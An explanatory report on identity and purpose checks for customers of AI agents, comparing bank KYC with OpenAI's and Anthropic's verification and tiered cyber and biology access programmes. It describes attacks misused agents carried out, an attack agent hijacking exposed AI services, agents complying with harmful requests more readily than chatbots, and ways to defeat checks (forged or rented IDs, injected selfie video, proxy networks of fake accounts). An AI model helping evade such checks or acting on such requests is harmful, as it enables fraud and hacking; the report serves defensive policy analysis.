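# Know-your-customer checks for AI agents, and how they would tighten as robots spread

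## What customer checks are and how AI agents are sold

Know your customer, or KYC, means establishing who a customer is, judging the risk they pose, and monitoring the account afterwards. The law requires banks to do it, chiefly to stop criminals moving money under false names. Companies that sell access to AI models have begun to copy it. OpenAI verifies identities before it gives access to its latest models, according to the research firm Forrester in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic asks some customers for a government photo ID and a picture taken with their phone or webcam.

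These companies increasingly sell AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools, software or machines. The comparison with banking is close enough to follow step by step. The main difference is that a bank sells a narrow service, holding and moving money, while an AI provider (any company that sells access to a model, whether it built the model or only hosts it) sells something closer to general labour.

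### The four steps in a bank

The international standard for customer checks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. Its Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, publishes the text as *Recommendation 10*. The standard bans anonymous accounts and requires banks to verify each customer's identity against independent sources, find the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, understand what the account is for, and monitor transactions for as long as the relationship lasts. In practice, banks also judge each customer's risk and report suspicions, which a separate recommendation covers.

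Identification is the most prescriptive part. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires a bank to collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before opening an account. The bank then has a fair amount of discretion in how it verifies the customer's identity. It can look at a passport or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's records or a public database, but it must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must also compare customers with government lists of known or suspected terrorists, keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, and decide in advance what it will do when verification fails, including when to refuse or close the account.

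How much more the bank checks depends on how risky it judges the customer to be. FATF's examples of higher risk include businesses that handle a lot of cash, companies with nominee shareholders, ownership structures more complicated than the business seems to need, and customers the bank never meets in person. Its examples of lower risk include listed companies and public bodies. A bank might ask a higher-risk customer where the money comes from, require a senior manager's approval, or review the account more often. It can do less when the risk is lower.

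The bank then uses what it learned at the start as a baseline for monitoring. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that runs these rules, gives the customer's typical number of monthly deposits as an example of such a baseline in its *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026). Banks need not refresh their information on a fixed schedule, but they update it when monitoring turns up a reason to.

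Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank suspects, for instance, that the money comes from crime, or that the transaction is unusual for the customer and has no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days to file from when it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it has not yet identified a suspect. It may not tell the customer about the report.

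Suppose a small company that imports machine parts wants a bank account. Its three owners hold 60, 25 and 15 percent. The bank takes the company's name, address and taxpayer number and looks at its incorporation papers. It must also identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more, plus one person who runs the company, so it checks the two larger owners and the managing director but can leave out the third owner. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), which introduced this duty, explains that criminals could otherwise use the financial system anonymously through firms they own. The bank may rely on the company's list of owners unless it has reason to doubt it, but it must verify the identity of the people listed. Under the FATF standard, it must also confirm that the employee opening the account is authorized to do so.

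The company expects to send about ten wires a month to two suppliers, and the bank records that estimate. In the seventh month the company sends sixty, to people with no visible connection to machine parts. Sixty wires look odd only because the bank has the estimate to compare them with. The bank asks why, gets no sensible answer, files a report and considers closing the account.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

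An AI agent can act for its user, while a chatbot provides text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes the difference in terms of tools, which let an agent send an email or make a trade, where a plain language model can draft a letter or recommend a stock. By early 2026, agents could work alone for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST. They also do this with much less human oversight or help, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes in its description of an agent.

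Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them into tools for perceiving (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and acting (changing something outside the agent). Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of total use over those sixteen months. Stein estimated use from download counts and could not see whether agents called the tools afterwards, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Most action tools did tasks with moderate stakes, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were an exception and grew quickly.

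The customer's identity matters more when a provider sells an agent than when it sells a chatbot. A malicious person with a chatbot still has to commit the crime, and many would-be criminals fail at that stage, whereas an agent takes over much of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, citing several studies, that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same model does as a chatbot. A provider that relies on the model to refuse therefore gets less protection in the setting where a bad request does more damage.

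Agents can also increase the scale of an attack. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* reports that in autumn 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge watched one hacker's agents try to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeed at more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker had written fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. A successful attack typically took about 23 hours of probing and, by Fagerland's estimate, cost about $50 in model fees. He judged that one person had done what used to take a team.

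The person also needs less skill. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how well actors set agents to work together, now separates low-risk from high-risk actors, and that technical skill no longer does.

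All of this evidence comes from people who got caught, and some of them were careless. Fagerland found the hackers because they had left their control software open to the internet, and the beginner Fadilpašić described left major flaws in his work. The cases show fairly convincingly that an unskilled customer can now do serious harm with an agent, but they give much less indication of how many customers try.

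Checking passports would not necessarily have stopped them either. A beginner with no criminal record passes an identity check as easily as anyone else, since a passport carries no information about intent. Knowing who the customer is helps the provider in more modest ways. It makes a ban harder to dodge with a new email address, identifies someone who can be held responsible for what the agent did, and lets the provider compare that person's stated purpose with later behaviour. Closing one account also stops more than it used to, because one account can now do the work of a team. But these benefits depend on the account holder being the person who gives the instructions, or at least knowing who that person is. Whether that is so depends largely on how the customer reaches the model.

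### Five routes to a model

The simplest route is a **consumer app**, on a phone or in a browser. The provider runs the app, so it has the user's login, network address, conversation and any payment details. No other route brings the provider closer to the final user, but it may know little more about them than an email address and a card number, and people share accounts.

Software developers mostly use an **API key** instead. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, and the key is a secret string that the customer's program includes with each request. The provider sees which account pays and what the requests contain, but usually cannot tell which employee, client or automated process sent them. Requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from the customer.

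Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an attack agent that Symantec's researchers caught with a decoy, a fake AI service they had left unprotected on the internet. The agent's instructions were to find other people's exposed AI services and run up to 100,000 malicious actions through them without asking a human. The attackers also used stolen keys. Using other people's access saved them money, kept them anonymous and avoided the account bans that a provider would otherwise impose. The decoy did not execute the attackers' tools, so the evidence shows what they built and intended but not how well it worked. Attacks like this could put the wrong person in control of an AI service even if the provider had verified every paying customer perfectly.

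A company can rent a model through a **cloud platform** run by a large computing firm such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, often alongside the storage and servers it already rents there. The cloud firm holds the contract and the billing record, while the developer that trained the model may see neither the customer's name nor the requests. One firm can therefore know the customer while another knows the model best, and each lacks the other's information unless they share it.

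A **reseller** buys access and passes it on inside its own product, such as a customer-service tool or a coding assistant. The provider sees one large customer whose traffic mixes requests from perhaps thousands of strangers. Banks have the same problem when a customer is itself a financial institution, and FinCEN does not require them in every case to collect information on that institution's own clients. A US bank can also rely on another institution's identity checks, but only if that institution is under federal supervision, is subject to the same kind of anti-money-laundering rules, and certifies every year that it has its anti-money-laundering programme in place. An ordinary software company that resells model access has no such supervision, so a provider that relies on its checks is relying on a contract and the reseller's good faith.

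With **downloaded weights**, the customer copies the model itself and runs it on their own computers. After the download, the developer cannot see who uses the model or what they do with it, and has no account to close.

A determined customer can combine routes or move between them. The agents that Fagerland watched appear to have run on both Anthropic's Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, so a ban by Anthropic would have cut off only part of what the hacker was using. Even where the provider can see an account, its details can mislead about something as basic as the customer's country. Osawa reports that Anthropic had quietly flourished in China because businesses there, including big technology firms, found ways round its restrictions.

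### What a scheme has to answer

Any customer checks for AI have to establish who the customer is, what they may do, and whether their use is still within bounds.

AI providers have to establish who the customer is, much as banks do, but deciding what the customer may do is much harder for them than the matching judgement is for a bank. A bank has to judge whether money comes from crime or is going to it. An AI provider has to decide which customers get a capability and for what, when a hired security tester and a criminal might request it in the same words, about the same kind of website. Some customers will get it only for systems they own.

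The provider has some advantages in checking whether a use stays within bounds. When it handles the requests itself, it can read what the customer asked for, whereas a bank sees mostly amounts, dates and names. It can also stop the service at once, a flexibility that *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* stresses in arguing for checks on firms that rent out computing power. But the provider also needs a record of what the customer is supposed to be doing. Without one, a thousand login attempts on a stranger's server may look the same as a thousand on the customer's own.

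AI agents complicate these checks because the customer is no longer the one acting. Banks already handle a milder version of this problem when an employee opens an account for a company, and they check the employee's authority. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what a firm should know about an agent that handles money: who operates it, which model version it runs, what accounts and permissions it holds, how much it may transfer, what logs it keeps and how someone can withdraw its authority. Most of those items fit under the same three questions, but the firm needs answers for each agent as well as for the customer, and those answers go out of date when the agent gets a new tool or switches to another model.

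Robots add a fourth question: what machine is being moved, and where? Stein's examples of action tools already include steering a drone. A verified customer with an approved purpose and a clean record may be directing a two-kilogram machine in a fenced test yard or a two-hundred-kilogram one on a public pavement, and the provider could not tell which from the answers to the other three questions.

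## Checking who the customer is

AI providers identify customers mainly through identity proofing, which matches an account to a real person or organisation, usually with a government ID and a live selfie. OpenAI and Anthropic buy much of this process from Persona, a US firm, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

### From photo to decision

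The customer first photographs an ID. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards if the customer has the physical document and it is legible, undamaged and in date. It refuses photocopies, screenshots and scans, which makes leaked passport scans less useful to a thief. It also refuses digital IDs, such as the mobile driving licences that some US states issue.

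Persona then compares the details on the ID with official databases and anything else the customer has supplied. It asks for a selfie or a short series of them, looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera (liveness detection), and compares the face with the photo on the ID. A user posted this description in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The database comparison should catch an invented person, and the selfie should catch someone holding another person's passport. To compare faces, software reduces each one to a set of measurements called a facial geometry template. Anthropic's privacy policy has covered these templates since 8 July 2026, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

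Passing Persona's check does not guarantee access. One customer complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that OpenAI still refused access after Persona verified the documents on 8 August 2025. Anthropic can also ban a customer who passes. Its reasons for bans after verification earlier included opening an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. An ID would directly show a customer's age.

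The two companies treat customers who fail verification differently. Anthropic allows several attempts, and its staff will review the case if all of them fail. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, nobody can manually override a result, and the company gives no further details about a decision. A refused customer keeps the access they already had.

Persona keeps the ID and selfie after the check. Anthropic decides for how long, and its staff can open the records to review an appeal, but the company says it does not copy or store the images itself. Its help page does not specify the retention period, whereas US banks have a five-year rule.

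### Companies as customers

An organisation has to provide more. Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and business registration number, plus an ID and possibly a selfie from the person completing the check. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official business documents, a description of what the organisation does or intends to do with the service, and evidence that the applicant has authority to act for it. It may compare the answers with official registration or tax records and run what it calls "compliance or risk screening". That could include sanctions screening, which checks customers against government lists of people and firms that businesses may not deal with, but OpenAI does not say which lists it uses.

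Neither company's help page mentions checking who owns the business. A bank would have checked two owners and the managing director of the machine-parts importer in the earlier example. An AI provider that followed only these published steps could approve the same importer based on one employee's passport and a genuine registration number.

This gap affects a rule Anthropic already has. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that it does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A subsidiary in Singapore has a valid Singaporean registration number, which alone would not reveal the parent company. Anthropic may find the parent some other way, for instance from commercial registers.

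The check also covers the organisation, not the people in it. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made this point about OpenAI's scheme in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. One employee can verify a company, and hundreds of others can then use the model.

### What sets off a check

OpenAI introduced an ID check called Verified Organization in April 2025. Developers who wanted its most advanced models had to show an ID from a supported country, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations were not eligible. OpenAI's stated reason was that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage rules. Techzine suspected that OpenAI was also responding to abuse by groups allegedly based in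 North Korea, and to its own investigation into whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through the API. Forrester expected the scheme to help OpenAI tie each developer to a single organisation.

OpenAI has since tightened the limit. By August 2026, its *API Organization Verification* no longer mentioned 90 days and said each person could verify only one account or organisation. The basic check on a new API account is much weaker. It uses a phone number, and OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* says one number works for up to three accounts.

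Anthropic began its Persona checks in April 2026, for what it called a few use cases. Customers may face one when they use certain capabilities or during a routine integrity check. Biometric Update reports that a spokesperson told Business Insider the checks applied to a small number of cases where activity looked fraudulent or abusive. The July policy covers the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the policy applied to accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that showing an ID gave those users a way to appeal.

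Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* described Anthropic as the first major chatbot company to introduce such checks and contrasted it with ChatGPT and Gemini. The contrast with ChatGPT is slightly overstated, because OpenAI already used Persona to verify ages there. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also reserves the right to ask users for a government ID for compliance and security, and makes no exceptions.

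Verified Organization checks people before they get a capability, whereas Anthropic mostly checks consumers after something looks suspicious. Anthropic's approach requires far fewer innocent customers to show a passport, but a careful criminal whose activity looks normal may never have to show one.

Google, xAI and Meta ask for less, requiring no government ID from ordinary users of Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, according to *Top 7 AI Tools Compared*, an August 2026 comparison by IDScan.net. The company sells identity checks, though a finding that most chatbots don't require government ID hardly favours its business.

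Google checks the identity of some developers. One wrote in *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)* that requests were failing while an identity check was pending, although the error message gave used-up credit as the cause. Another reported in *Request for manual review* that Google still blocked the account after the phone, two-step login and age checks.

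Google is more selective about its cybersecurity tools. Its Fairwind programme, launched in September 2026, is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and trusted security partners, and has more than 650 partners, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Partners must use multi-factor login and restrict the tools to internal security teams. Google is in effect choosing customers by invitation, which probably gives it better information about each one than a passport would, but this does not scale to millions of accounts.

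Users sign in to xAI's Grok with an account on the social network X. xAI (2025) said it might let its models answer otherwise forbidden requests from "vetted, highly trusted users", such as safety auditors or large companies under contract. In its newer framework, xAI (2026) says it may reserve full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies, but it does not describe how it would check who they are. Meta sometimes asks for ID to secure an account, prevent fraud or confirm someone's age. People without a government ID may be able to use a student or library card.

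### How the checks fail

The simplest attack uses a forged ID. Checking the ID against a database can expose an invented name or number, but not details copied from a real person. A forger who copies real details still has to pass the selfie check. One way to do this is an injection attack, which feeds fabricated video into the verification software in place of the camera's picture. Entrust, an identity verification company, counted 40 percent more of these attacks at sign-up than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Entrust Team to Combat Identity Fraud* (2026). Entrust sells defences against such attacks, and its figure does not show how many succeed.

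A rented ID is harder to stop because the document is genuine and its owner passes the live face check. Someone else then uses the account. The only obstacle in the published rules is the limit on how many accounts each person can verify.

Criminals can also get inside a company that has already passed the checks. PYMNTS's *Google Lets Users Sign In With Video Selfies* (2026) describes "synthetic insiders", who use stolen identities, deepfakes and remotely controlled devices to get hired and then log in through approved accounts. An AI provider that verified the employer would see nothing wrong, because the accounts are approved. A shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business, presents a similar problem. Its registration is authentic, so a provider that does not ask who owns it has little reason to investigate further.

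Verification can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI found a technical fault in the verification process for Daybreak, its programme that gives approved security specialists fewer refusals on hacking-related work. It apologised, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their holders to apply again.

Stolen accounts need a different defence, because the theft happens after the identity check. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use a passkey locked inside a physical security key, which must prove its model when the customer registers it. A passkey is a secret that a device uses to sign a fresh challenge from a website at each login. The secret never goes to the website, so a fake login page cannot collect it. OpenAI does not accept passkeys on phones or in password managers, which can often sync to other devices.

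OpenAI set a deadline of 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It later gave existing members until 1 October, so the rule is now in force. A member who switches off the protection can lose access and then has to repeat the identity check and reapply. Organisations follow a separate process.

The hardware key makes a login much harder to steal, but a member can still lend the key to a friend. The key also offers limited protection once someone controls a computer where the member has already signed in. Litan said in 2025 that criminals hijack credentials by getting into a machine that is logging in.

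### Thousands of accounts under one hand

Anthropic reported the largest public example of mass fake accounts. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

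The developers reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access in bulk. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. It mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make the pattern harder to see. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, and it published its conclusions and a list of methods but not the underlying data. It said it was highly confident in naming each developer, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

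None of this shows how well the Persona checks work, because they began two months later. Anthropic said the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts were educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations, and it has strengthened verification for all three. The applicant's status matters for each of these, so a false claim to be a student or a founder may have been as useful as a false name, and a passport check would do little to catch it.

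A limit of one organisation per ID would slow such a network more if IDs cost more. Suppose someone wants 1,000 verified organisations at OpenAI within a week and can rent genuine IDs for an assumed $50 each, with the holder taking the selfie. Under the April 2025 rule, they would have needed 1,000 IDs, at a total cost of $50,000.

Under the older rule, one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days, or five in about a year (on days 0, 90, 180, 270 and 360). If earlier verifications stayed valid and ID holders charged only once, a patient buyer could have verified 1,000 organisations with 200 IDs, for $10,000. Under the newer rule, each person can verify only one organisation ever, so even a patient buyer needs 1,000 IDs, which cost $50,000. For comparison, opening 1,000 ordinary API accounts takes 334 phone numbers.

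The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's case averaged about 670 exchanges each. Renting an ID for each account at $50 would have added roughly 7.5 cents to the cost of every exchange and $1.2 million to the cost of the whole operation. Google's introductory price for its Gemini 4 Carbon model is $10 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*, so 7.5 cents would buy about 7,500 tokens. A company trying to copy a leading model would notice that cost but could probably afford it, while it would be ruinous for a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message.

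The number of willing people may be a tighter limit than money. A network of 24,000 verified accounts needs 24,000 people who have acceptable documents and will take a selfie, and any one of them could reveal the scheme. If a provider banned 5 percent of the 1,000 organisations every week, the operator would also need 50 new people a week to replace them.

### Privacy and exclusion

The people who object most to ID checks are often legitimate customers. In the 2025 forum thread, developers complained about handing biometric data to a company they had not chosen, and one read Persona's privacy policy as allowing it to share personal data with service providers that users had no agreement with. Several also described getting stuck after a blurry licence photo failed, because the retry link had expired and neither Persona nor OpenAI support resolved the problem. A solo developer wrote that the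 experience was a reason to line up alternatives to OpenAI. Forum threads attract people with problems, so this one doesn't show how often verification fails.

Persona's reputation has strengthened the privacy objection. When the messaging platform Discord announced tests of its age checks in February 2026, users objected that Persona had taken money from the fund of Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance-software company Palantir. A security investigation then found an uncompressed copy of Persona's interface code on servers authorised for US government use. Persona fixed the problem, said it did not work with federal agencies and called the concerns "conspiracies". Discord apologised for not explaining the tests and dropped the plan. Exposing interface code is much less serious than exposing passports, but users could not independently check whether the passports were safe.

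The law may also limit these checks. One poster argued that OpenAI's process breaks an Oregon law restricting businesses from electronically reading driving licences. The law allows private businesses to do this only for listed purposes, often forbids storing the data, and lets people sue for the greater of $1,000 or their actual damages. It defines reading as passing the licence through a device that can decipher its magnetic strip or barcode, and it is debatable whether photographing one for Persona counts.

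Other customers cannot take part. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories, and does not offer Daybreak in every region. An expired passport fails the check. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no alternative for people without current photo ID, but Meta accepts student cards, which gives some of them a way to verify their identity.

Google faced similar objections when it planned ID checks for Android app developers. Students and hobbyists said the checks would keep beginners out, and Google agreed to let them distribute apps to a limited number of devices without full verification, according to Biometric Update's *Google launches early access for app developer identity verification*. AI providers could similarly leave their less dangerous models open to unverified users. OpenAI partly does this already, since customers who fail its checks keep their existing access.

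Providers answer the privacy objection mainly by leaving the documents with the vendor. Anthropic says that it does not train models on verification data or share it for marketing, and that its contracts limit how its fraud-prevention partners may use it. Because Persona stores the images, a break-in at Anthropic would be less likely to expose them. But Persona also serves OpenAI and Roblox, so a break-in at Persona could affect customers of several companies. Anthropic must still disclose the data when the law requires it.

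A more thorough answer would be a credential that proves a fact about someone without revealing who they are. A government or bank would check the person once and put a signed digital statement on their phone. When an AI provider asked, the phone could prove cryptographically that the holder is over 18, or that they have not already registered with the provider, and send nothing else. The second proof would let the provider limit each person to one account without giving Persona a passport photo. It would not prevent people from renting out their identities, since someone willing to do a face scan for another person could lend them a credential just as easily.

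An anonymous check that shows only that a customer is a unique adult lets a provider keep a banned person from returning, but the provider cannot tell the police who broke into a company's network. As a compromise, the issuer could keep the customer's name and reveal it only under a court order. OpenAI and Anthropic currently refuse digital IDs, so both would have to change their rules before any of this could work.

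## Deciding what an approved customer may do

After identifying a customer, a provider must decide what that customer may use the model for. For most requests, the answer is the same for everyone. The decision is harder for dual-use capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic block much of this work in their ordinary models and loosen the blocks for customers whose purpose they have approved.

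### From a stated purpose to a permission

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how a provider could make this decision. The provider first works out who might misuse a dangerous capability and how, and weighs the likely harm against the benefits. It then writes a use-case policy, which sets out the uses that justify access. A customer who wants access submits a statement of intended use, and the provider reviews it against the policy. The provider also vets the customer, which could include reading their past queries. After approval, it keeps checking that the customer's requests match the statement.

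The provider can then either give everyone the same model and check for permission only when someone tries to use the dangerous capability, or run a separate, secured version for approved customers and remove the capability from the public one. The first method lets more people use the full model. It also adds a check outside the model, so a user who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past the check.

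Shah and colleagues compare the statement of intended use to a university procedure in which researchers planning dual-use experiments must submit their protocols to an Institutional Review Entity. This comparison fits better than one with the more familiar ethics boards that protect human research subjects. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), those boards have no authority over dual-use concerns or harm to outsiders, and cannot restrict what other people do with published findings.

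Even so, a university has a much easier job than an AI provider. It reviews protocols for particular experiments, written by its own staff, whose training and laboratories it knows. An AI provider has to rely on a stranger's description, which must cover months of requests that nobody has written yet.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

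OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what the tiers did in practice. A user asked for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For an approved customer, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asked for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused even for the approved customer. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more specialised work, built the attack and ran it successfully against the test server.

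The published request did not show who owned the website, and the customer had permission because of its tier. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so in May the tiers mostly reflected how far OpenAI trusted each customer.

In August OpenAI added two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Red is for advanced work, including authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI applied the tiers to its models like this:

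| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
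| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

Blue is less useful than it first appears because it doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers have to choose between the strongest model and the more permissive one. In May, approved defenders got fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI then called its smartest model. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but it's probably because loosening refusals does more damage on a stronger model.

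Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved businesses, though some individuals have it as an exception. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and its security skills, the work they want to do, and the workspace they will use. It weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Signing a contract or paying more does not guarantee access.

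Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular employees or API projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, employees also switch it on themselves before making a request. Customers may use Daybreak only in the organisation, workspace and project named in their approval. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from a network address on an approved list. Customers may not resell Daybreak, build it into a product or let their own clients use it.

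These conditions deal fairly well with the reseller problem, because a stranger using the customer's public chatbot never reaches the loosened model. They have also become easier to meet. In June, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work, but it now lets a company with public products turn on Daybreak for its internal projects alone.

The conditions on approved customers mostly limit where their requests come from. OpenAI lets customers test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but it publishes no requirement that they register those systems in advance. In May it listed "approved-use scoping" among the things it needed to improve before widening access, and did not explain how the scoping works.

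### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

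This criterion is about what the customer protects, which is far easier to check than what the customer intends. A power company, for example, has an obvious reason to look for flaws in its own software. Under this approach, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools, too many to pick by hand.

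Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged the two in October and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals and organisations can apply.
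- **Red Team Access** adds authorised attacks and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move here.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at each access tier on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts per challenge. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Ten challenges from one benchmark is a small sample, but the increase from four completed attempts to 34 is large enough that the Red Team review matters far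 more than the Defense one.

Anthropic requires a security firm with an approved tier to get separate approval for each service it sells to clients. In one permitted arrangement, the firm's own staff use Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a client prompt the model freely.

### Biology

Biology has its own programmes because the same molecular design request can serve medicine or a weapon. In August 2026, Anthropic was still rerouting its Fable 5 model's requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. Vetted life scientists can now apply for a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards, so a penetration tester cannot use it to ask about viruses.

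OpenAI requires biology applicants to have a verifiable affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it also runs a special access scheme for selected institutions with service agreements, and weighs their governance and safety. Comparing the purpose with the mission is a sensible test because the applicant did not write the mission for the application. A cancer institute asking about tumour proteins would pass and a marketing agency asking about toxins would fail, but the test would not catch a malicious employee of the cancer institute.

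### Evidence and the customer's word

At the lower tiers, a provider relies heavily on what the customer tells it. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation applying for Defense Access verifies its business, describes its security work, accepts the terms and attests to some security controls. Help Net Security described eligible individuals as researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's current list of what individuals should prepare omits such a record. The list includes an ID, a description of their work and possibly a selfie. A criminal could write a convincing description, and a reviewer would have little time to test it because Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This may be acceptable for a tier that still blocked 46 of 50 attack attempts.

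Red Team applicants must supply evidence. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a vulnerability. A company's own testing team needs proof of its security programme, such as a current security certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It also needs certified staff, public work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

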